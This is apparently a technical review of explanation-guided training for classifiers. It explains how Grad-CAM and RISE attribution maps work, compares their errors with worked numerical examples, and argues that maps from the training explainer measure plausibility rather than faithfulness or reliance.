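# Evaluating attribution-based explanations with methods independent of the training objective

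## Training a model on its own explanations

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each of several labels. Most are neural networks with millions of adjustable parameters, and the score alone does not show which part of the picture produced it. An attribution map, or saliency map, assigns each part of the input a number meant to show how much that part contributed to the output. People usually view the map as a heat map laid over the picture. A method that produces such maps is called an explainer. Attribution maps for text classifiers assign numbers to words instead of pixels.

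Much of the interest in these maps comes from concern about shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) traces many failures of neural networks to rules that rely on shortcuts. These rules do well on standard benchmarks but perform poorly under other conditions.

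Chest X-rays are a well-documented case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% carried a pneumonia label, with images from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. A network trained on the pool reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A network could also identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from either place, and heat maps showed one of the cues, a metal token that technicians put on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. When the team resampled the data so that both hospitals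 had the same rate of pneumonia, the gap in AUC between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals nearly disappeared (0.739 against 0.732). DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explainers to find the same fault in COVID-19 detectors.

A heat map can show that a network relies on the token, but it doesn't stop the network from using it. The obvious next step is to include the map in training and correct the network whenever the map highlights the wrong part of the input.

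### Ross and the input gradient

The usual starting point for this idea is Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their explainer is the input gradient: the derivative of the model's output with respect to each pixel, which is large where a tiny change to the pixel would change the output a lot. People mark the parts of each training image that ought not to matter, and training then minimises

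$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

The first sum is ordinary cross-entropy, which is small when the predicted probability $\hat y_{nk}$ is high for the true class $k$ of example $n$. The last is a standard penalty on large parameters $\theta_i$. The middle sum is new, and it penalizes gradients only at pixels marked as irrelevant, because $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has marked pixel $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. It shrinks the irrelevant gradients instead of enlarging the relevant ones because a confident and correct model can have small gradients everywhere, even on the evidence it uses, and nobody knows in advance how large the relevant ones should be.

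Their best-known test is Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square identifies the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. Marking the squares in $A$ brought test accuracy back to the level of the clean digits.

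That result can be trusted without an attribution map, because a network that still depended on the squares would have failed the test. Another of their experiments used tiny coloured images in which either of two rules gave the right label, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. With the corners penalised, it switched to the top-row rule, but the evidence for the switch was the location of the large input gradients, which were also what the penalty acted on. This difference in evidence matters for the work that followed.

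Ross and colleagues openly state the premise that *if* explanations describe the model's behaviour faithfully, constraining the explanations should constrain the behaviour. Input gradients are faithful in a narrow sense, because they are an exact first-order description of the model very close to a given input. They are not guaranteed to describe how the model responds to larger changes, such as removing the square.

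### The general objective

Later work keeps the structure and swaps the parts. In the form given by Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the model minimises

$$L_{\text{pred}}\big(f(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{exp}}\big(\xi(f,x,y),\,E\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the input, $y$ the correct label, and $L_{\text{pred}}$ the usual prediction loss. $E$ is the reference region, the part of the input that people have marked as the right evidence, usually with an outline (a mask) or a box. $\xi$ is the explainer, which takes the model, input and label and returns an attribution map. The explanation loss, $L_{\text{exp}}$, measures how badly that map fits $E$. An explainer used in this loss is called the training explainer. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes versions that add a third term to keep the maps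 simple.

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes a bad map relative to a bad prediction. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training. If $\lambda$ is far too large, the prediction loss has almost no effect, and in experiments by Ross and colleagues accuracy then fell to chance. Choosing the value with the best validation accuracy, the usual method, favours a model that exploits the shortcut, because validation data normally contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross's team suggest raising $\lambda$ until the two losses are about equal, and report that being wrong by a factor of ten does little harm.

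The training explainer $\xi$ has to be differentiable because training follows derivatives, and it has to take little compute because it runs at every step. It is therefore nearly always gradient-based, meaning that it computes its map from derivatives of the model's output. The two popular choices are input gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses derivatives to weight the network's internal feature maps and adds them up into a coarse heat map.

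Explanation losses can constrain attribution in different ways. Some, like Ross's, penalise attribution outside the reference region but don't restrict how it is distributed inside. This suits medical data, where a radiologist's box around a lesion also includes healthy tissue. A stricter loss rewards attribution inside the region or requires the map to match the region's whole shape. Dembinsky and colleagues test a loss of this type, which compares the map with the object's outline by cosine similarity. HINT, which Hagos, Belton and colleagues (2023) describe in *Distance-Aware eXplanation Based Learning*, uses Grad-CAM to teach a model to focus on the parts people consider important. CYBORG, a method for spotting synthetic faces, also includes human saliency in the loss.

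Other losses use no human annotations and require only that the maps be consistent. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) separates these from losses that use annotations. *Batch-CAM* (2025), by Ignesti, Moroni and Martinelli, trains each Grad-CAM map to match a class prototype, which is the average of all the images in that class. This avoids the work of annotation, but consistency doesn't show that the evidence is right. If every pneumonia X-ray has a token in the same corner, maps that always highlight that corner are consistent.

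### Plausibility, faithfulness and reliance

Saying that a model trained on its own explanations "looks at the right place" conflates three separate properties. Plausibility is how well an attribution map matches the reference region. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how well the map matches what the model's output depends on. Reliance is that dependence itself, regardless of what any map shows.

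In the X-ray example with the metal token, suppose the lungs are the reference region and the classifier's output depends only on the token. A map that highlights the token is faithful but not plausible. A different explainer might highlight the lungs for the same classifier. That map is plausible but not faithful, and it is the one that would reassure a radiologist. If someone then retrains the classifier so that its output depends only on the lungs, the first explainer might still highlight the token, perhaps because it responds to any sharp bright edge. The classifier would then rely on the right region, but the map would be neither plausible nor faithful.

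So each property can hold without the other two. But if a map is both plausible and faithful, it does show where the relevant evidence is. If it highlights the lungs, and the highlighted regions are the ones the output depends on, then the output depends on the lungs. Researchers who train models on maps hope that the maps will be faithful without training for faithfulness, so that only plausibility needs improving.

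Even a faithful map that highlights only the lungs doesn't show what information the model takes from them. Zech and colleagues divided X-rays from the National Institutes of Health into 49 squares and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Traces of the scanner or the image processing appear in most of the picture, presumably including the lungs, so the model could be using the lungs to recognise the hospital.

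### Two localisation scores

Papers on explanation-guided training usually report how well the maps locate the reference region, and two scores are especially common.

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, which counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel of the map lies on an object of the named category, and a miss otherwise. The score is the fraction of hits, averaged over categories. Zhang's team widened each object by 15 pixels to avoid penalizing very coarse maps. They also included a baseline that always picks the centre of the image, without using a classifier. It scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard photo collection, and 27.7% on the more crowded COCO images. The best explainer they tried scored 85.1% and 53.8%.

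The other score is the share of attribution mass inside the region:

$$\text{mass share} = \frac{\sum_{i\in E}|\xi_i|}{\sum_i |\xi_i|},$$

where $\xi_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$. It goes by several names, among them Importance Mass, energy-in-box and all-saliency precision. Suppose a map has six pixels of value 1 inside the region, and outside it one pixel of value 3 and one of value 1. The mass share is 6/10, yet the pointing game records a miss because the highest pixel is outside. The mass share takes in the whole map but depends heavily on the size of the region. A perfectly uniform map scores exactly the fraction of the image that the region covers, so a generous box flatters every model.

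The pointing game can leave little room to measure improvement. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Grad-CAM maps on bird photographs already scored 0.966 on the pointing game, with a mass share of 0.788, for a classifier trained on labels alone.

Both formulas compare a map with a region and do not use the model's output. They therefore measure plausibility, and a high value alone is not evidence of faithfulness or reliance.

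### Scoring with the training explainer

This limitation is more serious when the maps come from the explainer used in training, as they often do, because the score and the training target can then be almost the same. For example, suppose a map is scaled so that its values are non-negative and add up to 1, and the loss is the total value outside the region. The loss is then exactly one minus the mass share, so reporting the mass share of the same explainer's maps after training amounts to reporting how far the loss fell, though on new images.

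*Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, May 2026) trained 224 networks on VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists have drawn boxes around abnormalities. The networks covered seven diseases, seven versions of the explanation loss plus a plain baseline, and four values of $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 1. Every model trained with an explanation loss used Grad-CAM as the training explainer. The loss takes the half of the Grad-CAM map with the highest values and penalizes the model for the fraction of this region outside the boxes.

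All three of the study's explanation scores also use Grad-CAM. "Top-saliency precision" is the fraction of that same most salient half that falls inside the boxes, so it equals one minus the explanation loss. "All-saliency precision" is the share of the full map's total saliency that falls inside the boxes. "Annotation coverage" counts how many boxes contain at least a little saliency. The paper describes better scores as better "spatial faithfulness", but by the definitions above the scores measure plausibility. The evaluation uses no other explainer and doesn't test whether altering the image changes the diagnosis.

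The overlap does not even guarantee a rising score. Top-saliency precision was highest at the smallest $\lambda$ and fell as $\lambda$ grew, while all-saliency precision rose. Faruqui and Dubey interpret this as a trade-off between broad and concentrated maps, with median accuracy roughly stable. That may well describe the Grad-CAM maps correctly, but the study does not directly measure whether the diagnosis came to depend more on the diseased tissue.

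Faruqui and Dubey are more careful in their October follow-up, *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), which extends the method to 14 abnormalities at once. For one convolutional network, EfficientNet-B1, the Grad-CAM mass share rose from 0.140 without guidance to 0.553 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.625 at $\lambda = 1$, so a small weight on the loss produced most of the increase. Micro-F1, a measure of how good the diagnoses are, hardly changed, going from 0.690 to 0.692. The network may have swapped poor evidence for good evidence that was about equally predictive on these images, or it may have learned to produce different Grad-CAM maps for much the same decisions. The paper notes that Grad-CAM was used for both training and evaluation, and that the gains therefore do not establish causal faithfulness or agreement with other attribution methods.

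Hagos and colleagues also put Grad-CAM in the loss and then compute precision and recall on Grad-CAM maps. Liang and colleagues list several more methods that optimise the map they report. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a smaller group of studies that instead check faithfulness by hiding parts of the input, but in their reading most of the literature mainly assesses plausibility.

For text, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, make the same complaint about earlier analyses and show that checking only the explanations used in training can overstate the improvement. They trained a sentiment classifier so that the attention weights in its top layer would match the words people had marked as evidence. On a 0-to-100 scale, the attention weights' agreement with those words rose from 35.6 to 78.6. They also measured agreement with two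 other explainers. It barely changed for DecompX, which traces contributions through all the layers (58.5 to 58.4), and rose from 59.0 to 64.5 for ALTI.

A score from the training explainer is still useful for showing when a model has missed its training target. Any further conclusion requires maps from a held-out explainer, one used neither in the training loss nor to choose the model or its settings. The second condition is easy to overlook. Dembinsky and colleagues, for instance, chose which saved version of each guided model to keep by its combined loss on validation data, which included the explanation term, so the training explainer also affected model selection. For a model trained on Grad-CAM, one natural candidate is randomised input sampling (RISE), a perturbation-based explainer that hides random parts of the picture and records how the output changes, without using derivatives.

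## How Grad-CAM and randomised input sampling work

Grad-CAM and RISE each return a heat map for one image and one class. Grad-CAM runs the network once and combines values from inside it, while RISE runs the network thousands of times and uses only its output scores.

### Grad-CAM

Most image classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small pattern detectors, called filters, across its input and records how strongly each one responds at each position. Each filter's responses form a grid called a feature map. Filters in the late layers tend to respond to parts of objects, such as an ear or a wheel, and their feature maps still show roughly where those parts are. Later stages of the network usually combine information from different positions. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) therefore use the feature maps of the last convolutional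 layer, which they expect to offer the best compromise between identifying what is in the image and locating it.

Suppose that layer has feature maps $A^1, \dots, A^K$, each with $Z$ positions, and let $y^c$ be the network's score for class $c$ before the softmax, the final function that turns scores into probabilities. The procedure is:

1. Run the image through the network once (a forward pass) and keep the feature maps.
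2. Work backwards from $y^c$ to get its derivative with respect to every value in every feature map. This backward pass can stop at the chosen layer.
3. Average the derivatives over positions, which gives one weight per feature map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Add up the feature maps using these weights, and set negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

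5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the grid points.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues include it because positions with negative values probably belong to other classes, and because the maps located objects less well without it. A Grad-CAM map therefore shows evidence for a class but not evidence against it. If a dog in the picture lowers the score for "cat", the map for "cat" is blank where the dog is.

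For VGG-16, a widely used older network, the map has only 14 × 14 values, so each value covers a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. The smooth outlines in published heat maps come from interpolating between these values.

The third step replaces all the derivatives for a feature map with their average, which discards information unless the derivative is the same at every position. It is the same in one common design, used by ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet, which reduces each feature map to its mean (global average pooling) and then computes the class score as a weighted sum of these means. Draelos and Carin (2020) show in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that for such networks the weighted sum in step 4, before the ReLU, splits the class score exactly into contributions from each position, up to a constant factor. An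 earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), works only for networks of this design. Grad-CAM extends it to other networks, where this exact split is no longer guaranteed.

### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, start from a definition. The importance of pixel $\lambda$ is the average score of the model over randomly masked images in which that pixel is visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\big[f(I\odot M)\;\big|\;M(\lambda)=1\big]$$

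Here $I$ is the image, $f$ is the model's score for the class, $M$ is a random mask with 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If a pixel matters, masked images that leave it visible should score higher on average.

Only masks with $m(\lambda)=1$ count towards this average, so it equals

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{P[M(\lambda)=1]}\sum_m f(I\odot m)\,m(\lambda)\,P[M=m].$$

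There are far too many possible masks to sum over, so RISE draws $N$ of them at random, records the score $s_i$ that the model gives the image under each mask $M_i$, and uses the estimate

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{s_1 M_1(\lambda) + \dots + s_N M_N(\lambda)}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}.$$

The normaliser $N\,\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the expected number of masks in which a pixel is visible. With 8,000 masks and a keep probability of 1/2, it is 4,000. It is the same for every pixel, so it affects the scale of the map but not the ranking of pixels.

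Hiding pixels independently would work badly. The number of possible masks would be enormous, and fine speckle can upset a network's scores in ways that have little to do with the missing content. RISE therefore makes coarse masks:

1. Draw a small grid, 7 × 7 in the paper, and make each cell visible with probability 1/2.
2. Enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation to slightly more than the size of the image. For a 224-pixel image, each cell becomes 32 pixels wide and the mask 256 × 256. The borders between cells become gradual, so some pixels are dimmed and not fully hidden.
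3. Cut out a 224 × 224 window at a random offset, so that the cell borders fall in different places from one mask to the next.
4. Multiply the image by the mask, run the model, and record the class score.
5. After all $N$ masks, add them up, weighting each by its score, and divide by the normaliser.

Petsiuk's team chose by experiment to use 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. A 7 × 7 grid allows about 560 trillion patterns, so even 8,000 masks are a sparse sample.

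"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" includes a photograph of sheep in which ResNet-50 also detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. The paper suggests that black sheep were rare in the training data.

RISE hides parts of an image by multiplying them by zero after the usual preprocessing, which subtracts the average colour of the training images. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (Brunke, Agrawal and George, 2021) points out that the hidden areas are therefore equivalent to patches of that average colour, rather than black. The value that replaces the hidden part is called the fill value, and RISE maps depend on it.

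### A 2 × 2 example

Suppose a picture has four cells, with an ear in the top-left cell, a tail in the bottom-right cell, and nothing in the other two. The class score is 0.5 when only the ear is visible, 0.25 when only the tail is, and 0.75 when both are.

A small network with two filters and global average pooling can produce these scores. The first filter gives 1 at the ear and 0 elsewhere, and the second gives 1 at the tail and 0 elsewhere. Each feature map has a mean of 1/4. The last layer multiplies the first mean by 2 and the second by 1, then adds the results to get 0.75.

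For Grad-CAM, the derivative of the score is 2/4 = 0.5 at every position of the ear map and 1/4 = 0.25 at every position of the tail map, so the two weights are 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying each feature map by its weight and adding the results gives 0.5 at the top left, 0.25 at the bottom right, and zero in the empty cells.

For RISE, suppose each mask hides or shows whole cells, without interpolation or shifting, and neither filter responds to a hidden cell. When the ear is visible, the tail is visible half the time, so the average score is 0.5 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.625. When the tail is visible, the average is 0.25 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5. When an empty cell is visible, the average is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.375, because the cell itself adds nothing and the ear and the tail are each visible half the time.

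| Cell | Contribution to the score | Grad-CAM | RISE | RISE minus 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (ear) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Bottom right (tail) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Each empty cell | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |

The 0.375 is the average score over all masks. Subtracting it restores the 2:1 ratio between the ear and the tail, and this works for any additive score. If each cell contributes $c_\lambda$, the contributions add up to $F$, and the keep probability is $p$, then

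$$S(\lambda) = pF + (1-p)\,c_\lambda .$$

Every cell gets $pF$ whatever it contains. Subtracting this leaves the cell's own contribution, multiplied by $1-p$. If the score isn't additive, subtracting the average score leaves $1-p$ times the difference between the average score with the cell visible and the average score with it hidden.

The correction can change an evaluation. If the reference region is the top-left cell, the share of attribution mass inside it is 2/3 for Grad-CAM, 1/3 for the raw RISE map, and 2/3 for the corrected RISE map. The large difference between Grad-CAM and raw RISE on this score comes entirely from the constant. The pointing game uses only the position of the highest value, so all three maps score a hit. Many heat maps are also rescaled for display so that the lowest value becomes 0, which hides the constant from the viewer.

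### When the two maps stop agreeing

The maps agree because this example is unusually simple. Each feature is local, meaning it depends on only one cell. The score is additive, so each feature contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present. Hiding a cell removes its feature without adding anything.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) relates Grad-CAM to Shapley values. The Shapley value of a part is the average change in the score when that part is added to those already present, taken over all the orders in which the parts could be added. For an additive score this is the part's own contribution, so the Shapley values in the example are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0. Cai shows that when global average pooling directly follows the chosen layer, Grad-CAM gives the Shapley values of the positions in the feature maps, as long as a first-order (linear) approximation to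 the score is accurate. The approximation is exact in the example because the score is a linear function of the feature maps, but it may not be exact in a network with more layers after the pooling.

Grad-CAM and RISE no longer agree when the evidence is redundant. Suppose the score is 0.75 whether the ear, the tail or both are visible. When both are visible, slightly weakening either one doesn't change the score, so the derivatives are zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank. RISE includes masks that hide only one of them, and under those masks the score depends on the other. After the average score is subtracted, the RISE map has a value of 0.1875 in both cells.

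Suppose instead that the score is 0.75 when both features are visible and zero otherwise. If the network computes this as a threshold on their total, Grad-CAM gives each feature 0.75. The corrected RISE map is 0.1875 in both cells, as before, so it can't show whether the model needs both features or only one. The raw RISE values do differ, at 0.75 for the redundant features and 0.375 for the jointly necessary ones. Grad-CAM describes how the score responds to small changes in the complete image, while RISE averages over images with about half their content missing, so the two maps can disagree even when both are correct.

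Grad-CAM and RISE can also disagree because Grad-CAM normally uses the score before the softmax, while RISE normally uses the probability after it. Probabilities add up to 1, so evidence for one class lowers the probability of the others. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, shows this with a picture of a dog and a cat. In the RISE map for "dog", the cell with the cat scored lower than a neutral cell, because revealing the cat reduced the probability of "dog". Using the same output for both explainers would remove this source of disagreement.

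### Grad-CAM's errors

Averaging the derivatives causes errors when a network weights the same feature differently at different positions. For example, suppose a 2 × 2 feature map has the value 1 in both left-hand cells, and the last layer gives a weight of 0.5 to the top-left position and 0 to the other three. The bottom-left cell then has no effect on the score. Grad-CAM averages the four derivatives to 0.125 and applies that weight to the whole feature map, so both left-hand cells get 0.125. HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's proposed alternative, multiplies the value at each position by its own derivative and gives the correct 0.5 and 0.

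Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, measured this error in a network that could not use part of the image. They permanently cut the connections from the lower nine of the fourteen rows of VGG-16's last feature maps, then trained the network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The cut prevented the bottom 24% of the image from affecting the output. The right label was still among the network's top five predictions for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the cut. The test pictures, two sets of 100, showed one animal in the visible area and another of the same class in the bottom strip.

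A correct map would be blank in the strip. The team divided the norm of the map inside the strip (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by the norm of the whole map. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on one set of pictures and 21.6% on the other. A uniform map would score 49%, so Grad-CAM did favour the visible area, but it still put a good deal of attribution on an animal that the network could not use. Two related methods, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, set their weights by masking the input or switching off feature maps instead of using derivatives. They scored between 18.5% and 21.0%, hardly better, which suggests that the problem is giving each feature map a single weight, however that weight is found.

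HiResCAM scored zero, but it made the opposite mistake of leaving out pixels that had influence. Its maps were blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image had no influence. Positions higher up in the feature maps also respond to pixels further down, and HiResCAM left those pixels blank. This failure of locality also affects Grad-CAM in networks with global average pooling, where the map can show exactly which positions in the last layer produced the score without showing precisely which pixels produced the responses at those positions.

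Grad-CAM's errors can make its maps look more plausible than those of a more faithful explainer. Draelos and Carin tested two networks that end in a single fully connected layer without global average pooling. For this design, HiResCAM provably shows the locations in the last convolutional layer that the model used. Crowd workers compared the two explainers' maps for 250 combinations of image and class, and for most classes they judged Grad-CAM's maps to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the objects' true outlines (31.8% against 29.1% in the ResNet-34 variant). These errors can also make a sound model look bad. In chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, where HiResCAM showed that the model had used the lungs.

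### RISE's errors

The random choice of masks adds noise. In the 2 × 2 example, the tail should score 0.125 more than an empty cell. With 100 masks, the standard error of that difference is 0.065, about half the difference. With 4,000 masks, the standard error is 0.010. A real image has more cells whose presence or absence changes the score, so the noise is usually worse. Petsiuk and colleagues report noisy maps, especially for pictures with objects of different sizes.

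Brunke's team tested whether RISE produces consistent maps by running it three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Each run used 32,768 new masks, four times as many as the original paper used for the same network. The team counted maps as agreeing if the distance between them was within a limit, which they set with the help of a histogram and a visual check. The three maps agreed for only 389 of the photographs, though the exact count depends partly on the chosen limit.

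Sakowicz's results look much more reassuring. Over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, RISE maps from separate runs of 8,000 masks had an average structural similarity of 0.9996, where 1 means identical. The constant $pF$ may partly explain this. If it makes up most of each raw map, two maps can be very similar overall even when the small differences within each map, which carry the information, are still noisy.

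RISE can give a stable average over a whole test set even when noise makes the map for a single image unreliable. When Petsiuk's team repeated their pointing-game tests three times, the standard deviations ranged from 0.10 to 0.61 percentage points. A conclusion drawn from one image needs at least a repeat run with new masks.

RISE also assigns credit to irrelevant cells that happen to be visible together with relevant ones, which Sakowicz calls "saliency misattribution". More masks even out the accidental differences between irrelevant cells, but the 0.375 in the empty cells is an exact expected value, so it would remain even with unlimited masks. Sakowicz's claim that the misattribution diminishes as the number of masks grows is therefore only partly right. Subtracting the average score removes the 0.375.

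Raising the keep probability makes the relevant cells harder to distinguish. In the example, $p=0.9$ gives 0.725 for the ear, 0.7 for the tail and 0.675 for the empty cells. Sakowicz demonstrated the same effect on a real image. Lowering the probability increases the contrast, but each cell is then visible in fewer masks, and a network may not recognise anything in what remains. Sakowicz recommends keeping between 20% and 50% of the cells visible.

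The problem is worse when an image contains several copies of the same object. For a photograph of several goldfish, Brunke's team found that the maps failed to converge with half of the image visible but did converge with a tenth. To see why, suppose there are five fish in separate cells, and any one of them is enough for a score of 1. At $p=0.5$, a cell with a fish gets 1, and an empty cell gets about 0.97 because at least one fish is nearly always visible. At $p=0.1$, the empty cell gets only 0.41. The best setting therefore depends on what is in the image, which the person running RISE may not know in advance.

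Choosing the grid size involves a similar compromise, between the blurry maps that large cells give and the noisy maps that small ones give. Sakowicz found that grids finer than about 12 × 12 needed more than 10,000 masks. Small cells are also more likely to split a feature into unrecognisable halves, although the random shifts reduce this problem.

The fill value introduces an error that more masks cannot fix. Brunke and colleagues compared black, grey, white, average-colour and blurred fills, using only images whose maps had converged, and the maps still changed with the fill. In one photograph of a bird, the left wing stood out with one fill and the feet with another. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, attribute such problems to masked images that look unlike anything in the training data, because a network can give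 these images a high score without good reason. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues mention an oval region on a plain background, which a classifier may label a balloon. Qiu's team give a masked image less weight in the average when it looks untypical of the training data. The problem also occurs in medical images. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, that a patch of solid colour on a microscope slide doesn't look like any tissue.

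Brunke's team conclude that people should not use the current perturbation methods in practice. Their results justify distrust of a single RISE map made with a single fill value. They give less reason to distrust comparisons of models over many images, since averaging reduces the sampling noise. Averaging does not remove the effect of the fill value, so a comparison is more convincing if it holds for several fills.

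### Why Grad-CAM suits training and RISE suits judging

| | Grad-CAM | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Feature maps and derivatives | Inputs and output scores |
| Resolution | Grid of the chosen layer (14 × 14 for VGG-16) | 7 × 7 masks with random shifts |
| Cost per map | One forward pass and part of a backward pass | 4,000 to 8,000 forward passes |
| Randomness | None for a fixed network and image | Varies with the masks |
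| Fill value | Not needed | Average colour in the original method |
| Typical errors | Credit to places the network ignores; blank maps for redundant evidence | Credit to irrelevant cells; sampling noise; responses to the masks themselves |

RISE needs access only to a classifier's outputs, so it works with almost any image classifier, including a commercial product whose maker reveals nothing else. Brunke and colleagues, who worked at Volkswagen, mention checking suppliers' models as one use. Grad-CAM needs access to the network itself, which a team training a network already has.

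Grad-CAM needs much less computation than RISE during training. With 10,000 training images, adding Grad-CAM to the loss keeps the number of forward passes at 10,000 for each round through the data, with some extra work to compute the derivatives. Generating a RISE map for every image, with 4,000 masks each, would take 40 million forward passes per round.

A RISE map could in principle be used in a training loss, because it is a weighted sum of the model's outputs and so has derivatives with respect to the model's parameters whenever the outputs do. Computing those derivatives would require a backward pass as well as a forward pass for every masked image. Using only a few dozen masks would make this practical, but the map would be much noisier.

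Grad-CAM's maps contain derivatives, so training on them generally means differentiating a second time. This is unnecessary in networks with global average pooling and a single final layer, because the weights in step 3 are that layer's parameters divided by the number of positions. Draelos and Carin similarly note that HiResCAM needs no extra backward pass in networks that end in one fully connected layer.

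Evaluating a finished model takes much less computation. Producing RISE maps for 1,000 test images with 4,000 masks each takes 4 million forward passes, but these are run only once and need no backward passes. This is more computation than Grad-CAM requires, but it is feasible for most classifiers. It can become a burden for very large inputs such as whole microscope slides. Innani and colleagues list the thousands of forward passes per slide as one of the main practical limits.

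### Other common explainers

The same studies include several other explainers, and the names of the families vary. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, put Grad-CAM in a separate group of activation-based methods because it combines feature maps, while Innani's review counts it among methods based on backpropagation, which computes the derivatives. Covert (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, groups 26 methods, including LIME and SHAP, because they all simulate removing parts of the input. According to *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), occlusion and RISE replace the removed parts with zeros, LIME uses default values for images, and SHAP averages over a range of replacement values.

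Gradient-based explainers, apart from Grad-CAM:

- Input gradients, the explainer in Ross and colleagues' loss, are derivatives of the output with respect to each pixel.
- Integrated gradients accumulate those derivatives along a path from a reference image, often a black one, to the actual image.

Perturbation-based explainers, apart from RISE:

- Occlusion slides a patch across the image and records how much the score changes at each position.
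- LIME hides random combinations of small regions, fits a linear model to the resulting scores, and uses its coefficients as the attributions.
- SHAP estimates the Shapley value of each part of the input, usually by sampling, because an exact calculation for $n$ parts needs about $2^n$ runs of the model.

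## Why the training explainer cannot judge the result alone

Compute would be reason enough to train with Grad-CAM and evaluate with RISE, but there is also a logical reason that applies to any training explainer. Training changes the parameters to lower the total loss, and the explanation loss depends on the model only through the training explainer's maps. The explanation loss can fall in two ways. The model can rely less on the shortcut, in which case the map will also change if the explainer is reasonably faithful. Or the map can change while the output still depends on the shortcut as much as before. The explanation loss can be equally low in both cases, as can any other score that uses only those maps, so telling the cases apart requires information about the model that the maps don't contain.

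With a perfectly faithful explainer, the second kind of change would be impossible, because the map could change only when reliance did. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) assumes "a truthful explanation method", as do Ross and colleagues. The argument therefore depends on whether the explainers used in training allow a map to improve without a change in reliance.

### A two-feature example

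Input gradients do leave room, and a function of two variables is enough to prove it. Let $a$ be 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if it isn't, let $b$ do the same for a shortcut such as a token in the corner, and let the model's score be

$$f(a,b) = 0.2a + 0.8\,(3b^2 - 2b^3).$$

The expression in brackets rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $b$ goes from 0 to 1, and it is flat at both ends. The derivatives are

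$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = 0.2, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial b} = 4.8\,b(1-b).$$

The second of these two derivatives is zero at $b=0$ and $b=1$, the only values that $b$ takes. A penalty on the squared gradient at the shortcut, like the one Ross and colleagues use, is therefore already zero for every possible picture. When the object and the shortcut are both present, the gradient map assigns all the attribution to the object.

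But deleting the shortcut from that picture lowers the score from 1 to 0.2, while deleting the object lowers it only to 0.8, so the score depends mostly on the shortcut.

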